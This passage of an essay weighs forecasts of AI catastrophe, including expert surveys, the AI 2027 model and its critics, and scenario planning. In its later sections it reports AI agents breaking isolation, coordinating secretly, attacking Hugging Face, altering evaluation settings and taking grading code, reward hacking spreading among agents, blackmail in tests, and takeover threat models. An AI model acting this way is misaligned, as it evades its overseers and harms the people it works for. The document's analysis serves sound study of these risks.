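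Better conditions did little to resolve the disagreement. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues later brought together 22 forecasters and experts who disagreed about AI. The worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptical group's was 0.12%. The two groups looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds. By their own estimates, one of the best would narrow the 20-point gap by only about one point. They were much closer on whether AI would have some severe effect on humanity within a thousand years, which the worried group put at 40% and the sceptics at 30%.

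So the two sides disagree about more than how soon advanced AI will arrive. After the tournament, the organisers asked the superforecasters to suppose that artificial general intelligence would exist by 2070. Their median probability of extinction by AI rose from 0.38% to 1%, still well below the 3% that the experts gave without that assumption. Most superforecasters apparently doubted that such an AI would kill everyone, however soon it came.

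People who gave high estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear war and disease. The estimates may partly reflect how dangerous a person finds the world in general. This pattern could also be reasonable, since someone who thinks governments handle crises badly should worry more about all three.

### What the first results showed

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the forecasts with what happened. AI beat expectations on all four of the measures below, and the percentages are the probabilities that each group had given to the result that occurred:

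| AI result | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |

The experts gave the Olympiad result nearly four times the probability that the superforecasters did, so by Bayes' rule it is moderate evidence that the experts understood AI progress better. Multiplying the ratios for all four results gives about 65, but that exaggerates the evidence, because whatever made AI better at one of these tests probably made it better at the others too.

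The experts did worse than the superforecasters on green technology. Their median forecast for the 2024 price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 a kilogram, while the superforecasters expected $4.50 and the actual price was $7.50. The experts also overestimated the capture of carbon dioxide from the air by more than the superforecasters did. They had expected more progress than the superforecasters in both AI and green technology, which made their forecasts more accurate only for AI.

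Across all the questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both did far better than educated members of the public, but the typical participant was no more accurate than a rule that predicted no change or one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably.

The Institute divided the participants into four groups by their short-range accuracy and found no consistent relation between accuracy and beliefs about long-range risk, so the results don't show whom to believe about extinction. If there had been a strong relation, readers could have trusted whichever view the best forecasters held. The lack of one is less informative, because the participants may have differed too little in skill for 38 questions to separate them, or skill at predicting test scores may have nothing to do with judging whether an AI would turn on people.

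Waiting until 2100 wouldn't settle the matter either. If humanity is still here, that outcome will have been only 1.03 times as likely on the superforecasters' figure (99.6%) as on the experts' (97%), so it would be very weak evidence in the superforecasters' favour.

### The panel's current estimates

The Institute now regularly surveys a larger group. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the panel's 339 experts, who include computer scientists, economists, company staff and policy researchers. The panel also has 60 superforecasters, and the Institute puts the same questions to members of the public.

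The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the results of a survey from May and June 2026. The panellists estimated the probability that AI would directly cause a catastrophe, again meaning the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. They did so for a world of slow progress, in which AI in 2030 is merely a capable assistant, and one of rapid progress, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical work. The middle row of the table, which assumes neither, comes from the same survey by way of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026):

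| Median expert estimate | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| No assumption about progress | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| If progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Optimists and pessimists agreed that rapid progress is more dangerous because it leaves less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would lead to protective laws before one killed a tenth of humanity. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion of damage, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. So the low extinction estimates that superforecasters gave in 2022 don't mean they think AI is safe.

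Anyone who uses the table has to decide how likely rapid progress is. The Institute asked its expert panel what share of the panel would say, in December 2030, that the world most resembled each scenario. The panel's figure for the rapid scenario was 23%, which the Institute reported in 2025 as a 23% chance of that scenario by 2030. A reader pointed out that a share of votes isn't a probability. If you are certain that a candidate will get 55% of the vote, you think the candidate is certain to win. The blogger titotal pursued the point with the Institute, which corrected the report. The 23% therefore can't be used as the probability of the table's bottom row.

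The panel has also been slow to expect rapid progress. In 2025 the median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would substantially help to solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous problems in mathematics. AI solved one in 2026. In the spring of 2026 the median expert predicted that by the end of the year AI could complete software tasks of 3.4 hours with 80% reliability. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that METR measured 3.1 hours for an Anthropic model before that survey had closed. Experts and superforecasters have both raised their expectations since 2025, though mostly by small amounts. If they still underestimate the pace of progress, the bottom row deserves more weight than they would give it, but this doesn't show that its figures are right.

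### Different questions, different numbers

Another group of experts seems far more alarmed than the panel, which put the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 at 0.3%. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports on 272 experts who rated 24 kinds of AI risk over three rounds. They thought that 18 of the 24 each had at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years.

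Most of the difference probably comes from how the two groups defined "catastrophic". The 272 experts could count an outcome as catastrophic if it involved more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or a global collapse of democracy and civil rights (University of Queensland, 2026). The panel's definition requires about 800 million deaths, so the same person could consistently give both answers.

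The same applies to two surveys of AI researchers that appear to conflict but asked different questions. AI Impacts' *FAQ* reports that in a 2023 survey of nearly 2,800 researchers, the median estimate for the probability of something like human extinction was 5% on most versions of the question and 10% on one. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI* describes a survey that asked researchers to describe their concerns in their own words, and only 3% were most worried about existential risk. A researcher can put extinction at 5% and still worry more about fraud or unemployment, which are much more likely.

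The format of an answer may matter even more than the definition. When the tournament's organisers surveyed the public, people who answered in odds, such as "1 in 1,000", put the chance of extinction about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages (1 in 33 million rather than 3%). An employee of the Institute expected a smaller effect among the tournament's participants, because most of the experts already had settled views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. That is plausible, but nobody measured the effect among participants, and an effect a thousand times weaker would still be as large as the whole gap between the experts' and superforecasters' medians.

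The panel's figures also exclude takeovers that kill fewer than 10% of people, which Carlsmith's estimate includes. The panel's 5% does not confirm Carlsmith's original 5%.

### What separates the camps

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)*, surveyed 111 researchers, engineers and graduate students and found that their opinions fell into two groups. One group saw AI as a controllable tool. Its members tended to agree that future AIs will have no goals of their own, that people can always turn them off, and that talk of catastrophe is overblown. They also wanted artificial general intelligence sooner than the other group did, which saw AI as an uncontrollable agent that would develop a drive to preserve itself. Even so, 77% of the whole sample agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

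The camps also differed in what they had read. Only 21% of the sample knew at least a fair amount about instrumental convergence, one of the premises of the usual argument for AI risk. Among those who knew well or fairly well what scalable oversight is (how people could supervise AIs more capable than themselves), 15% agreed that we can always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it.

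Worry could equally lead to familiarity, because people who find a danger plausible are more likely to read about it. Astrologers, for example, know more about astrology than astronomers do and are also more likely to believe in it. Field's data allow a partial test, because each participant read a short, randomly chosen passage, either a warning or an ordinary news article about AI. Opinions hardly changed, whichever passage participants read. Reading a short passage is not the same as knowing the literature, but the result gives little support to the view that sceptics would change their minds if they knew the arguments.

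The correlations are fairly weak. Familiarity with instrumental convergence accounts for about 5% of the variation in whether people think the risks are overstated. About one in ten of the people Field emailed replied, and perhaps ten of the respondents worked on AI safety, most of them from a single fellowship. The survey is better evidence that two sets of opinions exist than of how common each is or why people hold it.

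### Can a government use these numbers?

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, say that it should not. They argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways:

- By counting similar cases. Insurers estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, who form what statisticians call a reference class. Extinction by AI has none, and proposed substitutes, such as the extinction of animals or the industrial revolution, tell us nothing about whether people would lose control of a superintelligence.
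- By calculating from a tested theory. Nobody has seen an asteroid wipe out a civilisation, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can work out how rare the large ones are. No comparable theory covers AI, where the unknowns are future technology and how people will govern it.
- By pointing to a good record. This works for elections, but Narayanan and Kapoor deny that anyone could acquire such a record for rare catastrophes.

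They support the last point with a thought experiment. One forecaster always gives the true probability of every event. Another does the same but never goes below 1%. If the two forecast different events, with probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 100%, it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the first is better.

This number is so large partly because very few of the events are rare. A test that used only rare events would be much quicker. Suppose a forecaster gives each of 300 unrelated events a 1% chance when the true probability of each is one in a million. If the forecaster were right, about three of the events should happen, and there would be only a 5% chance that none did. Seeing none happen would therefore be fairly strong evidence that the estimates were too high. Forecasters could build a track record on rare events this way, but hundreds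 of suitable questions would be hard to find, and skill at judging coups or dam failures might not carry over to AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who believe that AI will change the world are more likely to study it, and people who fear it are more likely to forecast its risks. They add that if any estimates deserve trust, they should be those of forecasting experts, because research has found that domain experts forecast less accurately. The tournament's later results weaken this argument, since domain experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and the superforecasters were further off on AI.

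Molly Hickman, who had left the Forecasting Research Institute for the forecasting site Metaculus, replied that people who refuse to give probabilities still rely on them. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, and Hickman asks by how much. Words such as "negligible" also mean different things to different readers, while with numbers two people can see exactly where they disagree and how far new evidence has moved them. Hickman's example is Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. While commentators contradicted one another, the forecast on Metaculus rose from 34% in mid-December to 70% two weeks before the invasion.

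Hickman is right that a government can't avoid having some view of the probability, since doing nothing is sensible only if the risk is low or nothing would help. But in the Ukraine example, the method worked when troops were visibly gathering and the outcome was known within weeks. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, two of whom helped organise the tournament, wrote before it began that forecasting tournaments suit this subject badly, because feedback on accuracy is slow and good proxies for long-run outcomes are hard to find (*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, 2022).

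In practice, the two sides disagree less than they seem to. Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that make sense for a range of possible risks and help even if the risk is negligible. One of their readers answered that the policies should also help if the risk is high. A government could do this by checking whether a measure is worth taking at both 0.38% and 3%. If it is, the government doesn't need to know which group was right. The quality of the estimate matters for measures that are worth taking only at the higher figure, and for those, Narayanan and Kapoor's criticism is hard to answer.

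### Which experts?

Judging a takeover scenario takes several kinds of expertise. People who build AI know most about what the next systems will be able to do. Forecasters know how often dramatic predictions come true, though superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that resolve within about two years. People who study war, cyberattacks, disease and industry are best placed to judge whether an AI could defeat humanity.

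Warnings from the people who build AI have become much more forceful. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of leading AI companies state that there is "a real risk" of AI's capabilities accelerating beyond people's power to understand or control them. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, a prominent safety researcher, sees a "meaningful risk" of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". These people can see systems that the public cannot, and many of them would lose money if governments slowed the industry down. Their statements are good evidence that progress is fast and that control is not assured. They are weaker evidence about whether an AI could overcome armies and governments, because employees of AI companies have no special knowledge of that subject. Neither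 statement gives a probability to compare with the panel's.

Occupation made little difference to the answers in the panel's first three surveys. The Institute compared computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers in pairs on each question about AI progress. Only 32 of the 408 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference, and chance alone would produce about 20. The results did not support the popular idea that economists are more sceptical than company staff. But the questions covered progress and adoption, so the groups could still differ about conflict.

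These surveys consult specialists in conflict less than any other experts. Vermeer's team at RAND asked what it would physically take to kill everyone, and reached a more cautious conclusion than many AI researchers do. But military experts have studied only wars between people. Nakamura knew more about chess than almost anyone, yet he misjudged how much an extra rook would help him against the chess engine Leela until he had played the games. Generals and epidemiologists can't get similar practice against a superhuman AI.

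It would make sense to ask each group about the step it understands and combine the answers as conditional probabilities. AI researchers could estimate what a system will be able to do, and security specialists could estimate what it could achieve with those abilities. Both groups would need to picture the same system, since a security specialist who is thinking of today's chatbots will give a useless answer about Agent-4.

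### Agreement among people who share their sources

Agreement between experts is impressive when they reach it separately. If they have all read the same few books and scenarios, they may share the same mistakes, and averaging won't remove those. Statisticians have a formula for this. If *n* people's errors are equally large on average and any two people's errors have a correlation of *r*, the average of their estimates is as accurate as the average of

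*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

independent people. With an invented correlation of 0.2, the panel's 339 experts are worth about five independent ones, and adding a thousand more would barely change that.

Nobody knows the real correlation for AI catastrophe, but there are reasons to think it is substantial. In the tournament, 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, in which AI risk is a major concern, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Among the sceptics, McCluskey found that many superforecasters shared the view that recent AI progress was the latest in a long series of disappointed hopes. On all four AI measures, both groups were wrong in the same direction, so averaging their forecasts would have left a large error.

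Narayanan and Kapoor read the explanations that participants gave for their estimates of extinction risk, and found few quantitative models. Participants imagined an AI taking over vital systems by persuading the operators, or cooling the planet to make its computers run faster. An expert's probability may therefore be partly a judgement of scenarios the reader already knows, in which case the scenario and the probability are not separate pieces of evidence. The experiments on imagination suggest that imagining the scenario may also have raised the expert's estimate.

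AI models now make such forecasts as well. On a dashboard that the Institute launched in September 2026, the median forecast of four leading models put the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2100 at 12.3%, more than twice the human experts' 5%. The figure deserves some weight, because an AI model had matched superforecasters on one of the Institute's forecasting tests in July 2026. But the models learned from what people have written about AI risk, probably including many of these scenarios and surveys, so it would be wrong to treat their forecasts as four new pieces of independent evidence.

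People who disagree with experts still have to decide how far to move towards the experts' view. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, lowered his estimate of the risk of extinction from AI from 33% to between 20% and 25% after seeing the tournament's results. This is roughly equivalent to giving the experts' 3% between a quarter and two-fifths of the weight. Alexander did not move further because the sceptics' arguments, as McCluskey described them, seemed no better than ones he had already rejected. That is a fair reason to move less, provided that people apply the same test to experts who agree with them. Someone persuaded by AI 2027 should find out what else a worried expert's estimate is based on before treating it as further evidence.

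## Can scenarios be tested against events?

Events test a scenario better than experts who have already read it, but only if the scenario rules something out. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, who founded the AI company Mechanize, argue in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025) that the best-known case for AI catastrophe, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, rules out nothing.

Barnett and colleagues ask that a theory about what training does to AIs predict something about the AIs that already exist. They don't ask Yudkowsky and Soares to produce a hostile superintelligence as proof. Millions of people use AIs every day in situations that training never covered, and hardly anyone catches one plotting to kill everybody. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that friendly behaviour proves little, because companies trained the AIs until they behaved that way. Barnett and colleagues reply that a colleague's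 home-made cookies could also be part of a plot to poison the office, but nobody should believe that without specific evidence.

In their online appendix, Yudkowsky and Soares list misbehaviour by current systems that they think shows alien drives, such as Claude blackmailing people in tests and cheating on coding tasks, and the chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". Barnett and colleagues object that blackmail, cheating and antisemitism are thoroughly human. One reader answered that this hardly matters, since a superintelligent human with selfish aims would also be dangerous. That seems right, because the danger comes from a conflict of aims, however familiar the aims are.

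Another reader replied that the worst behaviour may not appear until AIs are very capable, because an AI that would lose a fight with humanity has nothing to gain by starting one. On this view, good behaviour today isn't evidence for either side. But people who make this argument can't also count every case of blackmail in a laboratory as support for their theory, unless they count a year without incidents slightly against it.

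The objection that takeover scenarios are unfalsifiable applies much more to their endings than to their beginnings. Nobody can check in advance whether a superintelligence would kill everyone, and nobody would be left to check the forecast if it did. The early steps are ordinary predictions that can be checked as events unfold. The AI Futures Project says one reason it wrote AI 2027 is that dated predictions let people work out years later who was right.

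### A story from 2021

Daniel Kokotajlo had tried this once before, in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT was released. *What 2026 looks like* (Kokotajlo, 2021) described the next five years of AI, one year at a time. He expected events to diverge from the scenario quickly, and he challenged anyone who criticized him for that to show an equally detailed story of their own from 2021 that had proved more accurate.

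| Year in the story | Prediction | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Chatbots are fun but erratic, and people pay for them | ChatGPT came out that November and was soon very popular |
| 2023 | Training one model costs hundreds of millions of dollars | Training runs did reach $100 million |
| 2024 | America restricts chip exports to China | It did so in late 2022 |
| 2024 | Excitement fades and chatbots gain users more slowly | Wrong |
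| 2024 | Kamala Harris wins the presidency | Donald Trump won |
| 2024 | AIs do not deceive people in clever ways | Mostly right, though in one experiment Claude tried to steer its own training |
| 2024–2026 | AI propaganda spreads, and splits the internet into separately censored territories | Wrong |
| 2025 | AIs play Diplomacy as well as human experts | Meta's Cicero came close in 2022 |
| 2025 | Developers get better answers by letting AIs work for longer | Right, and it began in 2024 |
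| 2025 | In contrived tests some AIs press "kill all humans" buttons, and few people are shocked | Several models chose to kill a person in a scenario that Anthropic invented |
| 2026 | AI assistants do serious paid work | Right |

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says that Kokotajlo "got it all right", then lists his errors about chips, Diplomacy and propaganda. In *Footnotes*, Kokotajlo and Lifland count among the successes the rise of chatbots and chain of thought, in which an AI writes out its reasoning before it answers.

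The record is impressive, but the people praising it are not neutral. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, co-wrote AI 2027 with Kokotajlo and Lifland. Nobody set a scoring rule in advance, and few people would remember the story if its predictions had been wrong.

The technical predictions also did much better than the social ones. Kokotajlo foresaw how developers would improve AIs, but misjudged an election, the public's enthusiasm and the effect of propaganda. Some of the correct predictions came true by a different route. In the story, useful assistants grow out of technology built to play Diplomacy, but companies actually trained them largely on programming and similar tasks. The story was also too cautious in one respect, since it includes nothing like an AI solving one of the Millennium Prize Problems.

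The story stops at the end of 2026, before any AI takeover. Kokotajlo later explained that an unfinished draft for 2027 included one, and that he stopped partly because takeover was difficult and confusing to write about. He wanted this on record because many readers who expected powerful AI to take 20 years or more had found the published years about right. People who expected a takeover in 2027 and people who expected nothing of the kind for decades could accept the same account of 2022 to 2026, so its accuracy is very weak evidence about which group is right.

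### The curve behind AI 2027

AI 2027 came with a mathematical model of when AIs would become superhuman programmers. One version of the model used METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI completes with a given reliability. At 80% reliability it was about 15 minutes in early 2025. The modellers assumed that it would next double in 4.5 months. They gave a probability of about 40% to a curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, so that *n* doublings take

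4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9ⁿ⁻¹) = 45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months.

One modeller thought that an AI would be a superhuman programmer when its horizon reached a month and a half of work, which takes about 10 doublings. Lifland thought the horizon would need to reach ten years of work, or about 16 doublings. On this curve, an AI would reach the shorter horizon in 29 months and the longer one in 37, so a horizon 80 times as long adds only eight months. If every doubling took 4.5 months, the shorter horizon would take just under four years and the longer one about six.

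The blogger titotal pointed out that the sum cannot exceed 45 months, so the horizon becomes infinite within four years, whatever it was at the start. Somebody tested this by changing the simulation's starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, 60 billion times shorter. The most likely date for superhuman programmers was still mid-2026, although the median moved to 2035.

titotal had several other objections. The modellers gave no range of uncertainty for the 10% figure and hardly any argument for it. They assumed that AIs would increasingly speed up AI research, and running that assumption backwards implied that research in 2025 was going 66% faster than in 2022. One of the modellers had separately estimated that AI tools had sped it up by only 3–30%. A graph that the authors circulated as their prediction did not come from the model at all. titotal also drew six curves that arguably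 fit METR's 11 data points. They put superhuman programmers anywhere from less than a year away to never.

Kokotajlo and Lifland paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes, and Lifland agreed to drop one of their arguments. Both forecasters still considered superhuman programmers by 2027 a serious possibility, and they asked whether anyone could offer a better model. titotal declined to offer one and recommended plans that would work however AI turned out. Lifland's next version did include uncertainty about the 10%, and his own dates moved about two years later.

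titotal was right about the curve. If a formula gives nearly the same date for AIs of almost any ability, the evidence about their ability is doing little work in it. This damages the scenario less than it might seem, because the authors wrote the story and the model in parallel, and say that the model took about 5% as much effort. Kokotajlo had first chosen 2027 using informal arguments and a cruder model. But many readers had assumed that the story came out of the calculations, and without them its date rests mainly on the judgement of a few people.

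Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) have since come closer to their critic's view. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, they say the time-horizon method has "huge weaknesses", because nobody knows which horizon would let a company do without human programmers, or whether any finite one would, and people disagree strongly about the shape of the curve. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers' work.

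### The predictions for 2025 and 2026

AI 2027 treats 2027 as the most likely single year for artificial general intelligence, but its authors' median dates ranged from 2028 to 2035. Suppose, for illustration, that someone gives 2026 a 5% chance, 2027 a 20% chance, 2028 a 15% chance, 2029 a 10% chance, and every later year less. 2027 is the most likely year, but the chance of arrival by the end of 2029 is only 50%. The commentary on MIRI's website warned in 2025 that, for this reason, people would probably look back on the scenario as too fast.

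That is how 2025 turned out. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) concludes that measurable progress went at about 65% of the predicted pace. These are some of the results:

| Prediction for 2025 | AI 2027 | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, by the middle of the year | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
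| First AI company worth $500 billion | June | October |
| Leading company's advantage over its American rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

The programming score had started at 72%, so it rose by 2.5 points instead of the predicted 13. The commentary on MIRI's website had already called a lead of three months or more "very wrong", so a rival forecast did better on that point. Most of the other descriptions of 2025 were accurate, including the description of agents as impressive in demonstrations but unreliable in practice.

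The 65% depends on the scoring method. Averaging the 15 individual predictions gives 75%, but seven of them were about computing power. The time horizon grew at 1.04 times the predicted pace when compared with a central run of the model, and at 0.66 times when compared with the mistaken graph. An outside check, *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), found that everything predicted for August 2025 had essentially happened by the end of September. It called this a delay of only a month, but AI 2027 was then less than six months old, and taking six months to make five months' progress is a pace of about 83%.

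AIs' contribution to AI research, which drives the plot from 2027 onwards, was the most important measure and the furthest behind. By one critic's reading of the authors' own figures, it had reached only 17% of what they predicted. Their expected dates moved later during 2025, then earlier again. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median for AIs that could replace a company's programmers had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

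In the autumn, METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it had historically, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) write in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that, if this is right, the speed-up from AI is five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. They all now expect AIs that make human AI researchers unnecessary to arrive in 2027, but they published quickly and warned that their modelling might contain errors.

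Other measures for 2026 give mixed results. To match the pace of AI 2027, the time horizon at 80% reliability had to reach about three working weeks by the end of the year. METR measured 3.1 hours in the spring, so the horizon would have had to double more than five times by December. The scenario also had the leading company earning $55 billion a year by 2026. According to Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI, OpenAI and Anthropic together reached $100 billion a year in July, so the larger of them was earning at least $50 billion a year with five months left.

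Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts by various groups. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were the only group that was too optimistic, and only slightly. Todd had been more optimistic than most, but predicted that AI would score 32% on the mathematics test FrontierMath by the end of 2026, and it reached 94% by September. AI 2027 was therefore unusual, because where it was wrong about 2025, it had mostly predicted faster progress than occurred.

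### Why being right about ability is not enough

A good record of forecasting AI's abilities supports only the steps of a takeover scenario that concern ability. In Carlsmith's estimate, certainty that AI would gain the necessary abilities would have raised the total probability only from 5% to about 8%. Someone who has forecast AI well may deserve a little more trust on the other steps too, but the 2021 story was least accurate about how people and politics would behave.

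Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, applies similar reasoning to a step before takeover. Lifland and colleagues give a 35–65% chance that AI will match top experts at virtually every mental task by the end of 2027. METR's estimate covers only the automation of AI research. Sceptics have usually accepted that AI research might be automated but doubted the next step, since doing well in other fields may require data that AI research cannot supply. METR's report doesn't address that step, so it gives sceptics no reason to change their minds about it, though it does give them a reason to expect to find out sooner whether they are right.

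Some warnings now have dates close enough to check. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that Paul Christiano sees a potential takeover within 6 to 12 months. A year without a takeover would not refute this unless the stated probability was high. A more informative test would examine the steps in the scenario that concern AIs' goals and whether people can control them.

### Agents that worked together

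Several of those steps occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their cybersecurity skills. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, METR (2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents seem to have acted mainly to learn how the test was scored, and less to steal the answers. According to OpenAI, five agents built on the work of others to run commands on the company's research computers, where they changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code.

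These agents got around their isolation, coordinated in large numbers, attacked an outside organisation and interfered with the people evaluating them. Each of these would be an early step in a takeover story. Karnofsky's sketch left open why AIs would coordinate, and these agents did so for a rather ordinary reason connected with their task. This makes coordination more believable, and a secret ambition to rule less necessary to explain it. But an agent that breaks rules to do well in a test may have no use for power once the test is over.

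*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Vaid, 2026) examines how reward hacking, which means getting a high score by cheating, spreads between agents. Vaid ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents based on six leading models, and registered the plans in advance. Among agents that rarely cheated when alone, 94% cheated after they saw a teammate's cheat accepted. Seeing the cheat rejected instead protected them very little, and the habit carried over to new tasks. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

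These results suggest that a company that runs safety tests on agents one at a time could badly underestimate what a thousand of them will do together, and that AIs might join in something harmful without sharing an aim beforehand. The experiments were about cheating, though, and agents that copy a teammate's shortcut might not copy an attempt to seize a data centre.

### Training that carried over

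Barnett and colleagues say that language models became far more obedient between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because OpenAI released them and patched the problems it noticed, without any grand solution to alignment. A critic can answer that the patches covered only the situations people had noticed.

Kutasov and colleagues (2026), at Anthropic, tested something close to this in *Teaching Claude Why*. They trained older Claude models to advise people facing ethical dilemmas, then tested them in fictional scenarios where the AI itself faced a dilemma. Misbehaviour on that test fell to about zero, even though advising somebody else is very different from facing a dilemma oneself. Training on stories about well-behaved AIs and on documents about Anthropic's principles for Claude also helped. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits.

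The result supports the view that training can give an AI broadly decent aims, and it counts against the view that training never affects behaviour beyond the cases it covers. It also shows how a company could fool itself. AI 2027 raises the possibility that an AI has learned to be honest only about things its evaluators can check, and direct training on test cases seems to have produced something similar. Such success is not yet typical. In December 2026 Jack Lindsey, of Anthropic's interpretability team, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly".

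### What each observation should change

None of these findings would greatly surprise either side. Barnett and colleagues themselves name reward hacking among the most plausible future risks, because existing systems already do it. If a pessimist had given an incident like the one in July an 80% chance by the end of 2026, and an optimist had given it 40%, someone who had thought the two equally likely to be right should now put 67% on the pessimist. If the optimist had given it 70%, that figure would be only 53%. Most optimists did not write down a probability, so they can easily say afterwards that they expected the incident.

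The observations can still change particular beliefs on each side:

| Observation | Someone who expects a takeover | Someone who expects people to fix faults in time |
|---|---|---|
| AI research speeds up about as AI 2027 predicted | Should expect the dangerous stage sooner | Should expect less time for each round of fixes |
| Hundreds of agents join an attack | Can cite a real case of coordination, but not of a wish for power | Should stop assuming that separate agents stay separate |
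| Cheating spreads between agents | Needs less of a shared plan in the story | Should test groups as well as single agents |
| Ethical training carries over to new situations | Should give more weight to the chance that training works | Gains some support, but only for certain kinds of training |

The two sides would learn more from watching what happens to a fault after a company fixes it. It would support the optimists' view if faults of this kind became rarer in more capable models, including in situations that nobody trained for, and the pessimists' view if they kept returning in forms that are harder to detect. Because a well-hidden fault would look like a successful fix, some of the tests would have to be ones that an AI could not recognise as tests.

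No AI is known to have gained lasting control of money, computers or an institution and kept it while people who knew about it tried to take it back. Every takeover scenario needs a later step of this kind, such as Karnofsky's "AI headquarters" or the position Agent-4 reaches once the committee lets it continue.

Barnett and colleagues think we would see smaller versions of this step first. They compare future AIs to Microsoft, which would be hard for anyone to shut down but could not conquer the world, and they expect people to learn from AIs at that intermediate stage. Yudkowsky and Soares think that engineers can test their methods only on AIs too weak to win, and that the methods must then work the first time on an AI strong enough to win. If they are right, the first AI to hold on to power against determined opposition might also be the last, so the absence of such an AI so far is little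 evidence for either side.

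## What are scenarios and war games good for if they do not predict?

Governments will have to decide what to do about advanced AI before anyone knows whether Barnett and colleagues or Yudkowsky and Soares are right. Generals, oil companies and water authorities face similar uncertainty, and many of them use scenarios to prepare for several possible futures without expecting any one scenario to come true.

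### Nuclear war, oil and influenza

Herman Kahn, a strategist at RAND in the 1950s, popularised the word "scenario" for this kind of planning, borrowing it from the film business. He wrote step-by-step accounts of how a nuclear war could begin and end. In *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), he listed possible outcomes for the United States, ranging from 2 million dead and one year of economic recovery to 160 million dead and 100 years of recovery. Kahn argued that these outcomes were very different, though many people thought of them all as the end of the world, and that it therefore mattered whether the country had shelters and evacuation plans. His critics said that he was making such a war easier to contemplate.

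Pierre Wack, who ran scenario planning at the oil company Shell, separated what was already bound to happen from what was still open. Heavy rain on the upper Ganges, for example, means that a flood will reach the cities downstream days later. In the early 1970s Wack thought a sharp rise in the oil price was similarly bound to come. Demand was growing fast, the United States had no spare capacity left, and some exporting countries already earned more than they could spend, so they had little reason to pump more. In October 1973 Arab producers cut supplies, and by January the price had roughly quadrupled. By Wack's account, Shell's managers understood what was happening sooner than their rivals did. An earlier set of scenarios, which only laid out the uncertainties, had not changed what Shell's managers did.

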